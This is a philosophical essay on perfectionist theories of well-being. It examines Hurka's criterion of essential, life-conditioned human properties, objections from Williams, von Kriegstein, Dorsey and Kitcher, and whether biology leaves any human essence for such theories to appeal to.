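# Grounding Human Goods in Human Nature: Perfectionism and the Problem of Selecting the Right Capacities

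## What does it mean to ground human goods in human nature?

Perfectionism, in moral philosophy, is the view that the human good consists in developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature. Thomas Hurka (2021), in the encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism*, counts Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas, Marx and Nietzsche among those who have held it. He distinguishes a broad sense of the term from a narrow one. Perfectionists in the broad sense list objective goods, such as knowledge, moral virtue and the achievement of difficult goals. Perfectionists in the narrow sense add that these things are good because each develops, to a high degree, capacities fundamental to the nature all humans share. Grounding human goods in human nature means being a perfectionist in this narrow sense.

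### Well-being, and things good in themselves

The good in question is well-being, or how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers also call it welfare or prudential good, where "prudential" means "for the person concerned", not "cautious". A life can go well in other respects too. A soldier who dies young to save strangers may have lived admirably but fared badly himself. Hurka distrusts the phrase "good for" and prefers to ask what is simply good, but Hasko von Kriegstein points out in *Perfection and Success* (2024) that Hurka is clearly interested in the same questions as well-being theorists.

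Some things are good only as means. Brad Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, gives money, medicine and sleep as examples. Other things are good in themselves, meaning that they make a life better whatever else they lead to. The same thing can be good in both ways (knowledge is often useful), so Hooker proposes a test that compares two lives as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the candidate good. If that life is no better for the person living it, the candidate is not good in itself. If it is better, we still have to check that the improvement doesn't come from an accompanying good, such as the pleasure people take in what they know.

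Theories of well-being differ over what is good for a person in itself. Hedonists hold that it is only pleasure and the absence of pain. Hooker describes an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years investigating a child's disappearance and dies wrongly convinced that she has solved the case. She got as much pleasure as she would have if she had been right, so a hedonist must say that the failure in itself did not make her worse off. Desire-fulfilment theorists can say that it did, because they think well-being consists in getting what one wants, whether or not one ever finds out. But their view has trouble with odd desires. If someone wants, for its own sake, to count the blades of grass along a street, it is hard to believe that finishing the count would do him any good apart from the satisfaction.

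Objective list theory, which Derek Parfit named in 1984, is the view that several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Hooker's list includes pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, but not appreciating beauty or living a morally good life.

### The complaint about lists

Hooker can explain, in a way, why friendship is on the list and beauty is not, since he puts each candidate through the two-lives test. But the test is applied to each item separately, so someone who accepts every result still doesn't know what knowledge and friendship have in common that puts them both on the list. Michael Prinzing, in *Explanatory Perfectionism* (2020), compares this to asking why a certain liquid boils at 100 °C and learning that it is water, and that water boils at 100 °C. That explains something, but it feels much less satisfying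 if nobody can say why water boils at that temperature.

The complaint that list theorists enumerate goods without explaining them is too quick. Christopher Woodard (2013), in *Classifying Theories of Welfare*, follows Roger Crisp in distinguishing enumerative theories, about which items constitute welfare, from explanatory theories, about why they do. Eden Lin has argued, in work that Prinzing endorses, that hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists all do some of both. Each names one or more properties that make things good and uses them to explain why particular facts benefit a person. If a philosopher gets a paper into a prestigious journal, the hedonist says this is good for her because it pleases her, and the list theorist says it is good for her because it is an achievement. Neither has a further explanation of why being pleasing or being an achievement should make it good for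 her.

So if the complaint has force, it applies to everybody. Perhaps it is a bigger problem for list theorists because they leave five goods unexplained where the hedonist leaves one. Guy Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, replies on their behalf that it is unclear what non-trivial explanation anyone could give. That is partly fair, since every explanation ends somewhere, but it is a poor reason to stop at any particular point if someone can explain further.

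### Aristotle's next link

Perfectionists hold that knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for human beings because each fulfils some part of human nature. Prinzing thinks this explanation could underlie any of the rival theories of well-being. The idea has intuitive appeal. Dale Dorsey's *Prudential Perfectionism* (2024) begins with his cat, for whom play and hunting birds are good, whereas successful projects and valued relationships are good for him. Part of the reason is surely that he and the cat are very different creatures. People reason about plants in the same way: a coastal redwood does well if it grows several hundred feet tall, but a rose bush doesn't need to be that tall to do well.

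The argument goes back to the first book of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle says everyone agrees that the highest good is happiness (*eudaimonia*, which is closer to living well than to a cheerful mood), but agreeing on the word gives people very little guidance on how to live. He therefore asks whether human beings have a function (*ergon*), or characteristic work. LibreTexts' *The Function Argument* gives his analogy that a good sculptor or flautist is one who performs the sculptor's or flautist's function well. If human beings also have a function, the human good should likewise lie in performing it well. To find that function, Aristotle sets aside what humans share with other living things, since plants also take in food and grow, and animals also perceive. This leaves a life of activity that follows reason, so he concludes that the human good is doing that activity well.

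The argument contains two claims. The first is that the good of a thing lies in doing well whatever is characteristic of its kind. The second is that a kind's characteristic properties are its distinctive ones, those that set it apart from other kinds. A perfectionist can accept the first claim without the second, as Hurka does by appealing to essential properties instead of distinctive ones.

Modern perfectionists also disagree about whether the idea of human nature is itself evaluative. Von Kriegstein examines the reductive version, whose defenders start from a value-free description of human nature, add one principle about value, and hope to derive the human goods from the two together. Neo-Aristotelians such as Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse treat human nature as an evaluative idea, and Richard Kraut, whose developmentalism is closely related to perfectionism, also rejects the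 reductive approach. The reductive version promises the most because, if it worked, it would explain value judgments by something other than more value judgments.

### The three parts of a perfectionist theory

Dorsey's *Three Arguments for Perfectionism* (2010) is the source of a useful breakdown of the view, which von Kriegstein restates. A complete theory needs:

1. The Perfection Principle: if a human being develops and exercises a capacity that is central to human nature, this is good for them.
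2. An account of which capacities are central, consisting of a criterion and a list of the capacities that meet it.
3. An account of what it is to develop and exercise those capacities, either one account for all of them or a separate one for each.

All perfectionists accept the principle but disagree about the other two parts. The word "central" is deliberately neutral between the proposed criteria (essential, distinctive, fundamental and so on).

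Hurka's argument that knowledge is good illustrates this approach. He counts a property as central to human nature if it is essential, meaning that humans could not lack it and still be human. He argues that theoretical rationality, the capacity to form beliefs in response to evidence, meets this criterion. He proposes that exercising this capacity to a high degree consists in having many true and justified beliefs that stand in complex relations to one another. Someone with many such beliefs knows a lot, so by the Perfection Principle, knowledge is good for people.

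The derivation also supplies a way to rank knowledge. Understanding the basic laws of physics ranks above knowing the batting averages of a team's middling players in one month decades ago, because it ties together many other beliefs and the batting averages tie together almost none. Hooker offers no theory of human nature, but he wants the same ranking for his list of goods and takes it from Hurka.

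Friendship is a harder case. Prinzing suggests that close relationships are good for humans because humans are social beings. But wolves live in packs, so if "central" means "distinctive", living with others doesn't qualify. The perfectionist then has to find a narrower capacity that only humans have, perhaps the capacity to make plans together or to care about someone for reasons one could state. The third part, development, raises another problem. A confidence trickster may use every one of these capacities, or something very like them, more skilfully than most loyal friends ever do. The perfectionist needs an account of development on which the friend develops the capacity and the trickster doesn't, and a reductive perfectionist can't base that account on the claim that friendship is better than fraud.

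### Fire, sex and killing for fun

The best-known attack on Aristotle's criterion comes from Bernard Williams, in *Morality* (1972). Williams argues that anyone who looked without preconceptions for what separates humans from other animals could just as well conclude that people ought to spend their time making fire, having sex without regard to season, or killing things for fun, since all of these are distinctively human. Pomona College's course notes on the book record two further worries. Some distinctively human powers serve good and bad purposes equally well, and passion is as distinctive as reason. Williams says that being helplessly in love is as much a human condition as approving rationally of someone's character, and that it is therefore absurd to insist that reason must always come first.

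Williams was writing about moral standards, whereas perfectionists about well-being ask what benefits a person. But both cases involve the step he attacks, from "this is what humans characteristically do" to "this is worth developing". Hurka uses the term "wrong-properties objection" for the charge that a concept of human nature includes properties not worth developing. This objection is half of the selection problem, which is the difficulty of stating a rule that picks out all and only the valuable human capacities without choosing them for their value. A rule can fail by including trivial or bad traits, or by leaving out things that are plainly good.

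Trivial traits are the least serious problem for perfectionism. Dorsey's example is farming, which he takes to be a specifically human capacity. Farming may well benefit someone who cares about it, but it's much less clear why it should benefit someone who has no interest in plants or livestock. Yet the Perfection Principle applies to that person too if the capacity is central. A stubborn perfectionist might accept this result and add that the benefit is tiny.

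That reply sounds much worse when applied to killing for fun. A perfectionist could still hold that the killer benefits from a monstrous activity, since a theory of well-being is not a theory of right action, but few want to. Von Kriegstein asks us to suppose researchers found that discriminating against perceived outsiders is a central human capacity. They may never find this, but it is a realistic enough possibility that we can reasonably ask whether we would then give up the belief that such discrimination is not good in itself or the principle that developing central capacities always is. He suspects that few people would keep the principle. The case is hypothetical, so it doesn't refute the principle, but it does suggest that most people's confidence in it depends on expecting human nature to turn out fairly nice.

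Dorsey takes his example of a good that perfectionism leaves out from P. G. Wodehouse. Bertie Wooster spends a restful afternoon at his club throwing cards into a top hat. The afternoon, or at least the pleasure of it, was good for him. If he was developing a central human capacity, it was perhaps a social one, since he had company. But Dorsey thinks the afternoon would have been good for him to some degree even if he had been alone and shown no excellence at all.

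If the perfectionist narrows the conception of human nature to exclude fire-making, Bertie's afternoon falls even further outside it. If the perfectionist widens the conception to include the afternoon, fire-making is likely to return. Dorsey admits that there may still be a conception of human nature that is just right. A missing good is easier to deal with than a bad trait on the list, because a theorist can concede that perfection is only one of several sources of well-being, as Hurka later did with pleasure, but adding sources of value does not remove the bad trait.

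### Why value can't do the selecting

Perfectionists could solve all these problems by counting a capacity as central if and only if it is good to develop it. This rule would exclude fire-making and killing for fun, and it could include whatever capacity Bertie was exercising. But perfectionists set out to explain why knowledge is good by saying that it develops a central capacity. Under the new rule, this amounts to saying that knowledge is good because it develops a capacity that it is good to develop, which doesn't help anyone who was puzzled by the bare list. George Sher, himself a perfectionist, states this constraint in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), in a passage that von Kriegstein quotes. Sher writes that his argument would be circular if he held both that exercising a fundamental capacity is what gives an activity its value and that "what makes a capacity fundamental is that its exercise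 is inherently valuable".

The constraint also applies to the account of development. Gwen Bradford, another defender of the view, used to write that the "excellent exercise" of central capacities is what has value. But "excellent" is already a word of praise, so a theorist who relies on it can exclude the confidence trickster without saying what the trickster does wrong, apart from being a bad friend. More recently Bradford has mostly written of exercising, developing or manifesting the capacities, and von Kriegstein conjectures that she saw this difficulty.

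Perfectionists may still consult their judgments about value. They can propose a rule on other grounds, work out which capacities it selects, and give it up if the results are absurd. The judgments then serve as evidence about whether the rule is correct, not as part of the rule. Von Kriegstein attributes an intermediate position to Hurka, in which the theory of human nature fixes the broad outline and judgments of value settle some of the detail. On this reading, Hurka claims only that knowledge is the most valuable of several plausible interpretations of what it is to exercise theoretical rationality to a high degree. The more detail a perfectionist settles this way, the less the theory explains.

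## Which human properties does Hurka's theory select?

Hurka worked out his account of human nature in *Perfectionism* (1993). In *On Normative Ethics* (2014), he recalled that his plan was to put "old perfectionist wine in new bottles". As a student, he had found in Aristotle, Leibniz and Hegel the idea that a good life develops whatever is fundamental to being human. He restated it using the view that things have essential properties, which Saul Kripke had persuaded many philosophers to accept.

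In the book, Hurka first looks for a concept of human nature that survives the wrong-properties objection. The objection applies to each concept separately. If a property meets a concept's criterion for belonging to human nature, but developing that property is plainly not good, then we must reject either the criterion or the Perfection Principle.

Hurka keeps the principle but changes the criterion. He is entitled to do this, up to a point, because "human nature" has several ordinary meanings, and refuting perfectionism on one of them doesn't refute it on the others. But a person should be able to accept the new criterion as an account of human nature before seeing which properties it selects.

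### Distinctive properties

Aristotle looked for what sets humans apart, so distinctive properties are the obvious place to start. Williams's examples of making fire and killing for fun seem to qualify, though one could argue that cats also kill mice for fun. But if that rules out killing for fun, then the criterion makes what is good for people depend partly on how cats behave, which is a worse fault than selecting any single nasty trait.

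Suppose astronomers found creatures on another planet who do mathematics and argue about their history. Reasoning would turn out not to be distinctive of humans, so on the distinctiveness criterion, developing it would never have been good in itself for any human being, even though nothing about human beings would have changed. The criterion also gives odd results over time. Neanderthals used fire too, so if they were a separate kind from us, using fire became part of our nature only when the last of them died.

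Reasoning would not count as distinctive if humans had to be compared with possible creatures as well as actual ones, because alien mathematicians are possible even if none exist. Possible creatures could also share almost any other capacity one can describe. This broader comparison would prevent new discoveries from changing which properties count, but it would leave only properties such as being human, which nobody can develop.

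Even if we count only actual creatures, humans may have no unique capacities. Gwen Bradford, who defends perfectionism in *Problems for Perfectionism* (2016), doubts that the features people call uniquely human really are unique. If no capacity is unique to us, a perfectionist who uses the uniqueness criterion has to conclude that humans have no nature to develop, and that none of the goods perfectionism describes are good for them. It would be strange if research on other animals could show this.

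The criterion also leaves out the healthy working of the body, since other animals breathe, digest and run. Aristotle was willing to exclude what we share with plants and animals, but Hurka is not. In *Perfectionism and Dignity*, Pablo Gilabert summarises Hurka's view as being that humans are living things with certain physical capacities and with theoretical and practical rationality.

### Essential properties

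A property is essential to humans if no possible human lacks it, whether or not other species have it too. If the ability to reason is essential to humans, it would remain so even if dolphins turned out to reason as well as we do. Robin Attfield (2024), in *Flourishing and Essential Capacities*, similarly holds that human flourishing consists partly in being able to exercise essential capacities, many of which other creatures share.

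The requirement that the properties be essential to humans rules out Williams's examples fairly easily. There could be humans who never lit a fire, and a community whose members could not understand the idea of killing for fun would still be a human community.

If we treat making fire and killing for fun as capacities rather than activities, it is less clear that any possible human lacks them. Someone who has never lit a fire could presumably learn to, and anyone who can form plans and enjoy things could, in principle, plan a killing and enjoy it. To get his result, Hurka has to say that making fire isn't a capacity of its own, but one of the countless things people can do with a general capacity for forming and carrying out intentions. That seems right, since nobody would list the ability to write a seven separately from the ability to write. But killing for fun is then also a use of that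 general capacity, so Hurka has excluded it as a property but not as a use of a property his theory keeps.

The essence criterion also admits some new and rather silly properties. Every human being is necessarily identical to himself or herself and necessarily occupies space. Nobody can become more self-identical, so including that property makes no difference. Occupying space is a bigger problem because it comes in degrees. Taken literally, the criterion implies that a man who gains twenty kilos has developed part of his nature.

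Perfectionists could exclude both properties, being self-identical and taking up room, by counting only capacities. Bradford, in a passage von Kriegstein quotes, says the central capacities are "capacities to engage in activities", and neither property is an activity. Hurka states his criteria for properties in general, so he uses the concept of human nature itself to try to exclude these two.

### Properties that depend on being alive

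One remedy is to require that a property be both distinctive and essential. This excludes making fire and killing for fun, which aren't essential, and self-identity and occupying space, which stones also have. But rationality then qualifies only if no other beings have it, so discovering rational beings elsewhere in the universe could overturn the whole account of the human good. The requirement also excludes the healthy body again. And if distinctiveness doesn't matter to a property's value on its own, it's hard to see why it should matter in combination with essence.

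Hurka selects the properties that are essential to humans and "conditioned on their being living things". On the most natural reading, a property is conditioned on being alive if nothing could have it without being alive. This excludes self-identity and occupying space, which stones also have, but keeps digestion and breathing. The restriction to life also has some independent support, since people readily talk about what is good for a horse or an oak but rarely about what is good for a stone. If a thing's good depends on its nature, it makes some sense that the relevant nature is the one it has as a living thing.

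The table below sorts seven properties by each criterion, granting Hurka's claim that both kinds of rationality are essential to humans.

| Property | Distinctive | Essential | Distinctive and essential | Essential and conditioned on life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making fire | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Killing for fun | In, unless other animals do it | Out | Out | Out |
| Being self-identical | Out | In | Out | Out |
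| Occupying space | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Having a functioning body | Out | In | Out | In |
| Theoretical rationality | In, unless others have it | In | In, unless others have it | In |
| Practical rationality | In, unless others have it | In | In, unless others have it | In |

Hurka's own criterion gives the results a perfectionist would hope for, without any conditions about other species. But the two entries for rationality in the last column depend on the further claim that only living things can reason. Many theologians have believed in angels, who think but don't eat, grow or die. If angels are even possible, then something could reason without being alive, at least in the ordinary biological sense, and the restriction to life removes the capacity Hurka most wants to keep. He could avoid this with a looser reading, on which a property is conditioned on life if human beings have it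 only while they are alive. A corpse still occupies space and is identical to itself, but it doesn't digest or reason. This reading gives the right answers for all seven properties, whether or not angels are possible.

The criterion may still let in too much. Von Kriegstein mentions Philip Kitcher's complaint that perfectionists might have to count producing elaborate sweat-stains as a human good. Human bodies sweat, and stones and corpses don't, so a man who cultivates impressive patterns on his shirts would seem to be developing something in his nature. I don't think this example is very damaging. Sweating is one small part of how the body controls its temperature, and a perfectionist can say that developing that capacity means controlling one's temperature well, not making stains.

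Illness is a harder case. Only living things fall ill, and perhaps no possible human being is immune to every disease, so being liable to illness looks essential to humans and conditioned on life. A perfectionist can reply, surely correctly, that illness is a breakdown of the body's capacities and not one of them. But this reply requires a distinction between a working body and one that is breaking down, and a perfectionist who wants a value-free account of human nature has to draw it without saying that working is better.

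### Finding out what is essential

So far we have assumed that rationality is essential to humans. Hurka supports this claim in two ways. He imagines humans without a given property and asks whether they would still be human, and he looks for the properties that best explain how humans behave.

Kripke's example of gold shows how thought experiments and science fit together. If we learned that gold only looks yellow because of some peculiarity of the atmosphere, we would conclude that gold isn't yellow, not that there is no gold. But a yellow metal with a different atomic structure wouldn't be gold, even if it looked just like it. We learn from the thought experiment that gold could lack its colour but not its inner structure, and we need chemistry to find out what that structure is and how it explains gold's weight and colour.

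A woman who loses her taste for hunting, her knowledge of fire and her left arm is still human. If she lost her entire living body and only a stream of thoughts remained, there might still be a person, but "human being" would no longer seem the right description. Hurka needs this kind of evidence to justify including the body.

The evidence for rationality is weaker. Newborns and people in the last stages of dementia can't weigh evidence or make plans, yet nobody seriously doubts that they are human. A perfectionist can answer that rationality is essential to the kind but not to each member, so that humans are creatures who grow into reasoners unless something prevents them. I find this plausible as a description of human beings, but it changes the meaning of "essential". Fire-making was excluded because a human could lack it, and the word now picks out something closer to what a normal adult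 has. Kitcher goes further and asks whether biology leaves any human essence to appeal to.

The appeal to explanation gives Hurka a better argument. Suppose the neighbours lit a fire because they were cold, believed that a fire would warm them, and intended to get warm. Fire is part of this explanation only because we asked about fire, but beliefs and intentions would help explain almost anything else the neighbours did on purpose. This gives us a reason to rank rationality above fire-making that doesn't depend on admiring rationality. Williams's unprejudiced observer lacks this reason because the observer sees only a list of things that humans do and other animals don't, and doesn't ask what explains them.

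Rationality may not be the only human property that explains a great deal. People who try to explain wars, fashions and office politics often mention the desire for rank or hostility towards outsiders, and they may be right that these motives run very deep. Hurka saw this problem in the 1993 book, which has a section titled "The Wrong Explanations?". In the 2014 essay, he writes that he still finds it appealing to ground the good in human nature, but is no longer so sure that a dispassionate look at our best explanations of human behaviour picks out "all and only" the properties worth developing.

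Hurka might try to exclude the ugly motives by going back to thought experiments. We can easily imagine a human being with no interest in rank, so that interest isn't essential. But by the same test rationality isn't essential either, since babies are human and can't reason. If the perfectionist relaxes the standard for babies, so that what counts is how humans normally develop, then an interest in rank may well get back in, because most people grow up with one. I don't see how the same standard could keep rationality and exclude the desire for rank, unless the explanations favour rationality by a wide margin. They might, but that is an empirical question, and Hurka's later doubt is mostly about its answer.

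### From theoretical rationality to knowledge

Even if theoretical rationality is central to human nature, Hurka needs a further premise to conclude that knowledge is good for people. The premise is that someone who exercises this capacity to a high degree has many justified, true and complexly related beliefs.

The argument depends heavily on this premise, because simpler kinds of reasoning are common. A dog that hears its lead being taken down and expects a walk has formed a belief in response to evidence. This is less of a problem for Hurka than for someone who relied on distinctiveness, since he doesn't require that the capacity be unique to humans. But it does mean that merely exercising theoretical rationality is a small thing which nearly everybody does all day long, and that the good lies in the degree to which one exercises it.

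There are several ways of measuring the degree. One could look only at the beliefs themselves, and at how many someone has and how much they take in. On that measure a conspiracy theorist with an enormous and intricate system does very well. One could add that the beliefs must be justified by the evidence available, which deals with most conspiracy theorists, or one could add that they must also be true. Only the last of these gives us knowledge, or something near enough. (Von Kriegstein notes that Hurka doesn't worry at this stage about the well-known cases, due to Edmund Gettier, in which someone has a belief that is justified and true only by luck.)

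Hurka picks knowledge from among these because he judges it the most valuable, and he is somewhat tentative even about that. So we can learn from human nature that the good in this area has something to do with belief and evidence, but we need a judgment of value to decide between justified belief and knowledge.

How much this matters depends on how much the interpretations differ. Suppose two historians date two charters with equal care and skill. One charter is genuine, and the other is a forgery that nobody alive could have detected. The first historian now knows when her charter was written, while the second has a justified false belief. Von Kriegstein argues that there is no reason to think the second historian exercised her theoretical rationality any less, since she was only unlucky. If the value comes from exercising the capacity, both historians have gained equally. The theory as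 Hurka derives it then places value on skilful thinking and justified belief, but no extra value on knowledge.

In the book, Hurka considers a related worry, that the value of knowledge should lie in the person alone and not in a combination of the person and the world. He replies that we can think of humans as "essentially situated" in the world, which helps to explain why it matters whether our beliefs match it. Von Kriegstein finds two ways to read this reply and thinks neither is sufficient. If being situated is itself one of the central properties, it isn't a capacity anyone can exercise, and the unlucky historian is just as situated in the world as the lucky one. If the idea is instead that we fully exercise our capacities only when conditions in the world are favorable, we need a reason to believe this. We can't appeal to the judgment that knowledge is better than false belief, because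 the theory was meant to explain that judgment.

Von Kriegstein advises perfectionists to accept the result. They can say that the value of knowledge lies wholly in something it shares with justified false belief. I think he is right that this is the most honest reply available, but it has a serious drawback. Most people who care about knowing when a charter was written would be unhappy to learn that a forger had deceived them, and learning that they weren't at fault wouldn't make them feel better.

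### From practical rationality to achievement

Hurka treats achievement as the practical counterpart of knowledge. Practical rationality is the capacity to form intentions and act on them, guided by beliefs about how to bring things about. It succeeds when the world comes to fit an intention, as theoretical rationality succeeds when a belief fits the world. An intention can rest on a well-grounded plan, much as a belief can be justified by evidence, and some aims organise many smaller ones, as some beliefs explain many others. Someone who successfully reorganises a failing hospital over ten years has to set hundreds of smaller goals, each for the sake of a larger one, and so exercises practical rationality to a higher degree than someone who flicks a pea into a glass.

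Bradford also derives the value of achievement from human nature, but she starts from characteristic capacities instead of essential ones. She includes the will alongside practical rationality, so effort counts as well as the quality of the plan. Hurka's version can explain why a complex achievement is worth more than a simple one, but it is less able to explain the value of a simple thing done with enormous effort, such as learning to walk again after an injury.

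The gap between exercising a capacity and succeeding is, if anything, more noticeable with achievement than with knowledge. Von Kriegstein describes two equally outstanding young women who submit equally strong applications to the University of Southern California in successive years. The first gets in, but the second doesn't, because in her year the university has reserved an unusually large number of places for recruits to the women's rowing team. The first woman's life seems to be going better in this respect. But it's hard to believe that she exercised any of her capacities to a higher degree, since the two cases differ only in what the admissions office did.

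A perfectionist can again accept that the good lies in competent pursuit and that success adds nothing. This seems harsher than it did with the historians, because most people think it mattered to the Wright brothers, and to how well their lives went, that the machine flew. Alternatively, a perfectionist can count success as part of a fully developed capacity because success is plainly better, which is how Hurka seems to settle the parallel question about knowledge. Hurka himself says how he chose knowledge over justified belief. Dale Dorsey's charge that Hurka tailored even the criterion of human nature to judgments he already held would be harder to establish, since each change of criterion has at least some rationale of its own.

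The theory contains one more value judgment, the Perfection Principle itself, and Hurka has always been open about this one too. In the 2014 essay he calls it "a substantive moral principle". Someone who rejects it can agree with everything he says about essences and still not care about developing them.

### The clever wrongdoer

Von Kriegstein mentions "sophisticated torturing procedures" among the things that a straightforward application of perfectionism may count as good for people. For example, the head of an interrogation department in a police state might read widely in psychology and medicine, train his staff with care, remember dozens of prisoners' stories, and plan each case months ahead. He might enjoy the work and nearly always get what he wants. Because he forms complex intentions, bases them on justified beliefs and carries them out, he achieves a great deal by Hurka's measure,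 perhaps much more than a nurse who sits with frightened patients and holds their hands.

Hurka can exclude killing for fun because it isn't essential to being human, but the interrogator is exercising practical rationality, which is the property Hurka wanted to select. Improving the criterion won't help, because the fault, if there is one, lies in the account of what it is to exercise the capacity to a high degree. On that account, the degree depends on how many aims someone has, how they fit together and whether they succeed, but not on what the aims are. This is largely why the account is informative, since one can apply it without already knowing which aims are good, but it is also why the account can't distinguish running a hospital from running a torture chamber.

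Hurka replies that perfection need not include moral virtue, though many earlier perfectionists assumed that a person who fully develops human nature must also treat other people well. So he can admit that the interrogator's life contains something good, a kind of achievement, and deny that this has any bearing on whether the interrogator acts rightly.

To decide how the interrogator ought to act, we have to consider everybody. Ishtiyaque Haji (2010), in *Consequentialist Perfectionism*, describes Hurka's basic moral principle as a requirement to promote the greatest development of the nature of all humans. The interrogator's victims have human nature too, and they lose their health, their ability to concentrate and plan, and sometimes their lives. Unless the numbers are very unusual, their losses far exceed his gains, so he acts very wrongly. Hurka recalls taking a long time to see that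 a perfectionist could say this. While he assumed that each person's task was to perfect himself, the clever wrongdoer was a much more serious problem.

Perfectionists have a good reason, besides avoiding counterexamples, to keep virtue out of the definition of perfection. If being kind is part of my own perfection, and I should ultimately aim at my own perfection, then I should help you because it will make my life better. Hurka thinks this is the wrong reason, and that I should help you because it will make your life better. He makes the point against contemporary neo-Aristotelians, but it applies to any perfectionist who tries to derive morality from self-development.

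The reply answers the question about right and wrong, but I don't think it fully answers the question about well-being. It may not be so absurd that a wrongdoer benefits from his skill. Many people enjoy stories about brilliantly planned bank robberies, and are willing to believe that planning one was the best thing the robber ever did with his life. Few would object if Hurka's theory implied only that. But most of those people would not say the same about the interrogator. His plans may have exactly the same structure as the robber's, so structure can't explain the difference.

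The moral reply also has a gap. According to it, torture is wrong because of what it does to the victims' capacities. As von Kriegstein describes it, the 1993 theory was purely perfectionist, and Hurka later gave it up for a view that also includes pleasure. On the pure theory, a method of torture that caused terrible pain for an hour and left no trace would be wrong only because the victim would otherwise have spent the hour thinking or doing something, which is a poor account of why it is wrong.

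George Sher builds more into practical rationality than Hurka does. On his account, the valuable exercise of practical rationality consists in basing one's decision on one's weightiest combination of reasons. If the prisoners' suffering gives the interrogator a very weighty reason to stop, then he is not exercising practical rationality well, however carefully he plans. The nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green went further. According to Gilabert, he concentrated on the human capacity for moral, deliberative agency, which a torturer presumably doesn't do much to develop.

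Hurka argues generally against this kind of move, again with the neo-Aristotelians as his target. If we define rationality without moral content, people can exercise it as much in malicious acts as in benevolent ones. If we define it to include the power to know and follow true practical principles, such as that we should promote others' happiness, we have assumed what we set out to show. Sher's version is not as plainly circular, because a theory of reasons might come from somewhere other than a list of human goods. But the theory still needs some basis, and someone who thinks the interrogator's reasons depend only on what he wants will conclude that he is reasoning very well. Human nature, in Hurka's sense, doesn't settle which theory of reasons is right.

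Hurka deals with the interrogator differently in his second book, *Virtue, Vice, and Value*, where he holds that loving what is good is itself good and loving what is evil is itself evil. Malice, the love of another person's evil, is therefore an evil in itself. The interrogator's life contains an achievement, but because he enjoys what he does to people, it also contains a great deal of malice, which may well outweigh the achievement. The nurse also does better on this account, because caring about someone's fear is good even when it takes no planning. This seems to me much closer to the truth about both of them. But the account takes some goods and evils as given, and Hurka himself says that perfectionism in the narrow sense cannot accommodate virtue.

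## Does biology leave a human essence to appeal to?

Kripke, from whom Hurka took his idea of essence, thought that species have essences much as gold does. He assumed that tigers have some internal structure that explains why they typically grow into striped, four-legged meat-eaters. If human beings have such a structure too, biologists could try to find it, and perfectionists could ask which capacities come with it. Most philosophers of biology now think that species have no such essences.

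### Gold and tigers

Having 79 protons in its nucleus is necessary and sufficient for an atom to be gold. This condition is intrinsic, meaning it concerns the atom itself and not its history or surroundings. The number of protons also helps explain why gold is yellow.

Since Darwin, biologists have treated a species as a branch on the tree of life, made up of populations that descend from common ancestors, rather than as a group defined by a shared essence. As Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer (2014) point out in *Recent Work on Human Nature*, a tiger must have tigers among its ancestors, or members of the species that tigers came from, while a piece of gold need not descend from another piece of gold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* uses the example of nitrogen, which could come into existence by chance in a universe that had never contained any.

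The members of a species also vary, and without variation species couldn't evolve. Even if every human alive today had a certain trait, a mutation could remove it from one couple's children, and those children would still be human. In *Human Nature*, Grant Ramsey gives the example of the Asian one-horned rhinoceros. The horn is a good way to recognise the animal, but a hornless calf would still belong to its mother's species (unless, very improbably, it was the start of a new one).

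Looking for something deeper than visible traits like horns hasn't helped. According to Kronfeldner and her co-authors, there isn't even one gene that all the members of a species have and no other organism has. Some people lack legs, inner organs or the capacity for language, and they are still human. Perhaps using language is sufficient for being human, at least on this planet, but it isn't necessary. Aristotle thought that humans were the only animals who could do mathematics, but plenty of humans can't, and he denied that slaves could deliberate.

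Species have vague boundaries, but that alone does not rule out an essence. Stephens (2019), in *Biophilosophy*, points out that hydrogen can have borderline cases too, when it is unclear whether a second proton belongs to a nucleus. Chemists still think that hydrogen has an essence. Species are different because membership depends on history.

### Hull's argument

The philosopher of biology David Hull gave the classic statement of what follows in *On Human Nature* (1986). Ramsey sets out his argument like this:

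1. The human species has no essence.
2. Natures are essences.
3. Therefore, the human species has no nature.

Hull used "essence" to mean intrinsic properties that are necessary and sufficient for belonging to a kind. If his argument works, the Perfection Principle has no application, because there are no capacities central to human nature for anyone to develop. Several philosophers have followed Hull in recommending that scientists stop using the term "human nature". Some add that the term has done harm, because people have used it to treat those with unusual traits as less than human.

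Even if humans have a relational essence, it is no use to a perfectionist. On the biologists' account, someone is human because they have human parents or, more exactly, because they belong to the network of mating and descent that makes up the species. (Hull allowed that a being made in a laboratory might qualify by having children with ordinary humans.) Nobody can develop or exercise the property of having human parents, any more than the property of being self-identical.

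A thought experiment suggests that descent is also the wrong kind of fact to explain what is good for someone. Samuels (2012), in *Science and Human Nature*, imagines an atom-for-atom duplicate of Barack Obama on a distant planet, unrelated to anyone here. This twin is human if species have intrinsic essences, but not if membership depends on descent. Yet if knowledge and friendship are good for Obama, they are presumably as good for his twin. So if biologists are right that membership depends on descent, what is good for the two men doesn't depend on belonging to *Homo sapiens*, though it may well depend on the capacities they share.

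### Kitcher's choice

Philip Kitcher used biology to argue against Hurka in *Essence and Perfection* (1999). He considers whether, if no single gene will do, the human essence could consist in having any one of a large set of genotypes, a genotype being an organism's genetic make-up. A narrow set would exclude some people whose genotypes are normal, while a wide one would include many genotypes associated with disease.

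The wide set is surely the right one for classification, since people with genetic diseases are human, but it gives a perfectionist no standard. She can't use it to say that a child with a genetic lung disease is missing something that belongs to human nature, because the child's genotype is in the set too. She could say that only the healthy genotypes fully express human nature, but she would need a reason for choosing them. The obvious reason is that they are better to have, but she can't appeal to that, because she is trying to explain what is good in terms of human nature.

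People develop capacities, not genotypes, and the same genes can have different results in different surroundings. So even if someone found a set of genes that could serve as a human essence, the perfectionist would still have to say which of the many things a person could become with those genes are developments of her nature.

Kitcher also objects to the properties on Hurka's list. Some human beings lack the physical capacities that Hurka calls essential and some lack rationality, while other primates seem to have a fair amount of it. According to Gilabert, Hurka answers that we can recognise additional norms for "almost-human" individuals, because they share some features with those who are fully human. Gilabert says that the label "leaves an awful taste in the mouth". It also means that Hurka uses "human" differently from biologists, since no biologist would hesitate to classify a severely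 disabled person as human.

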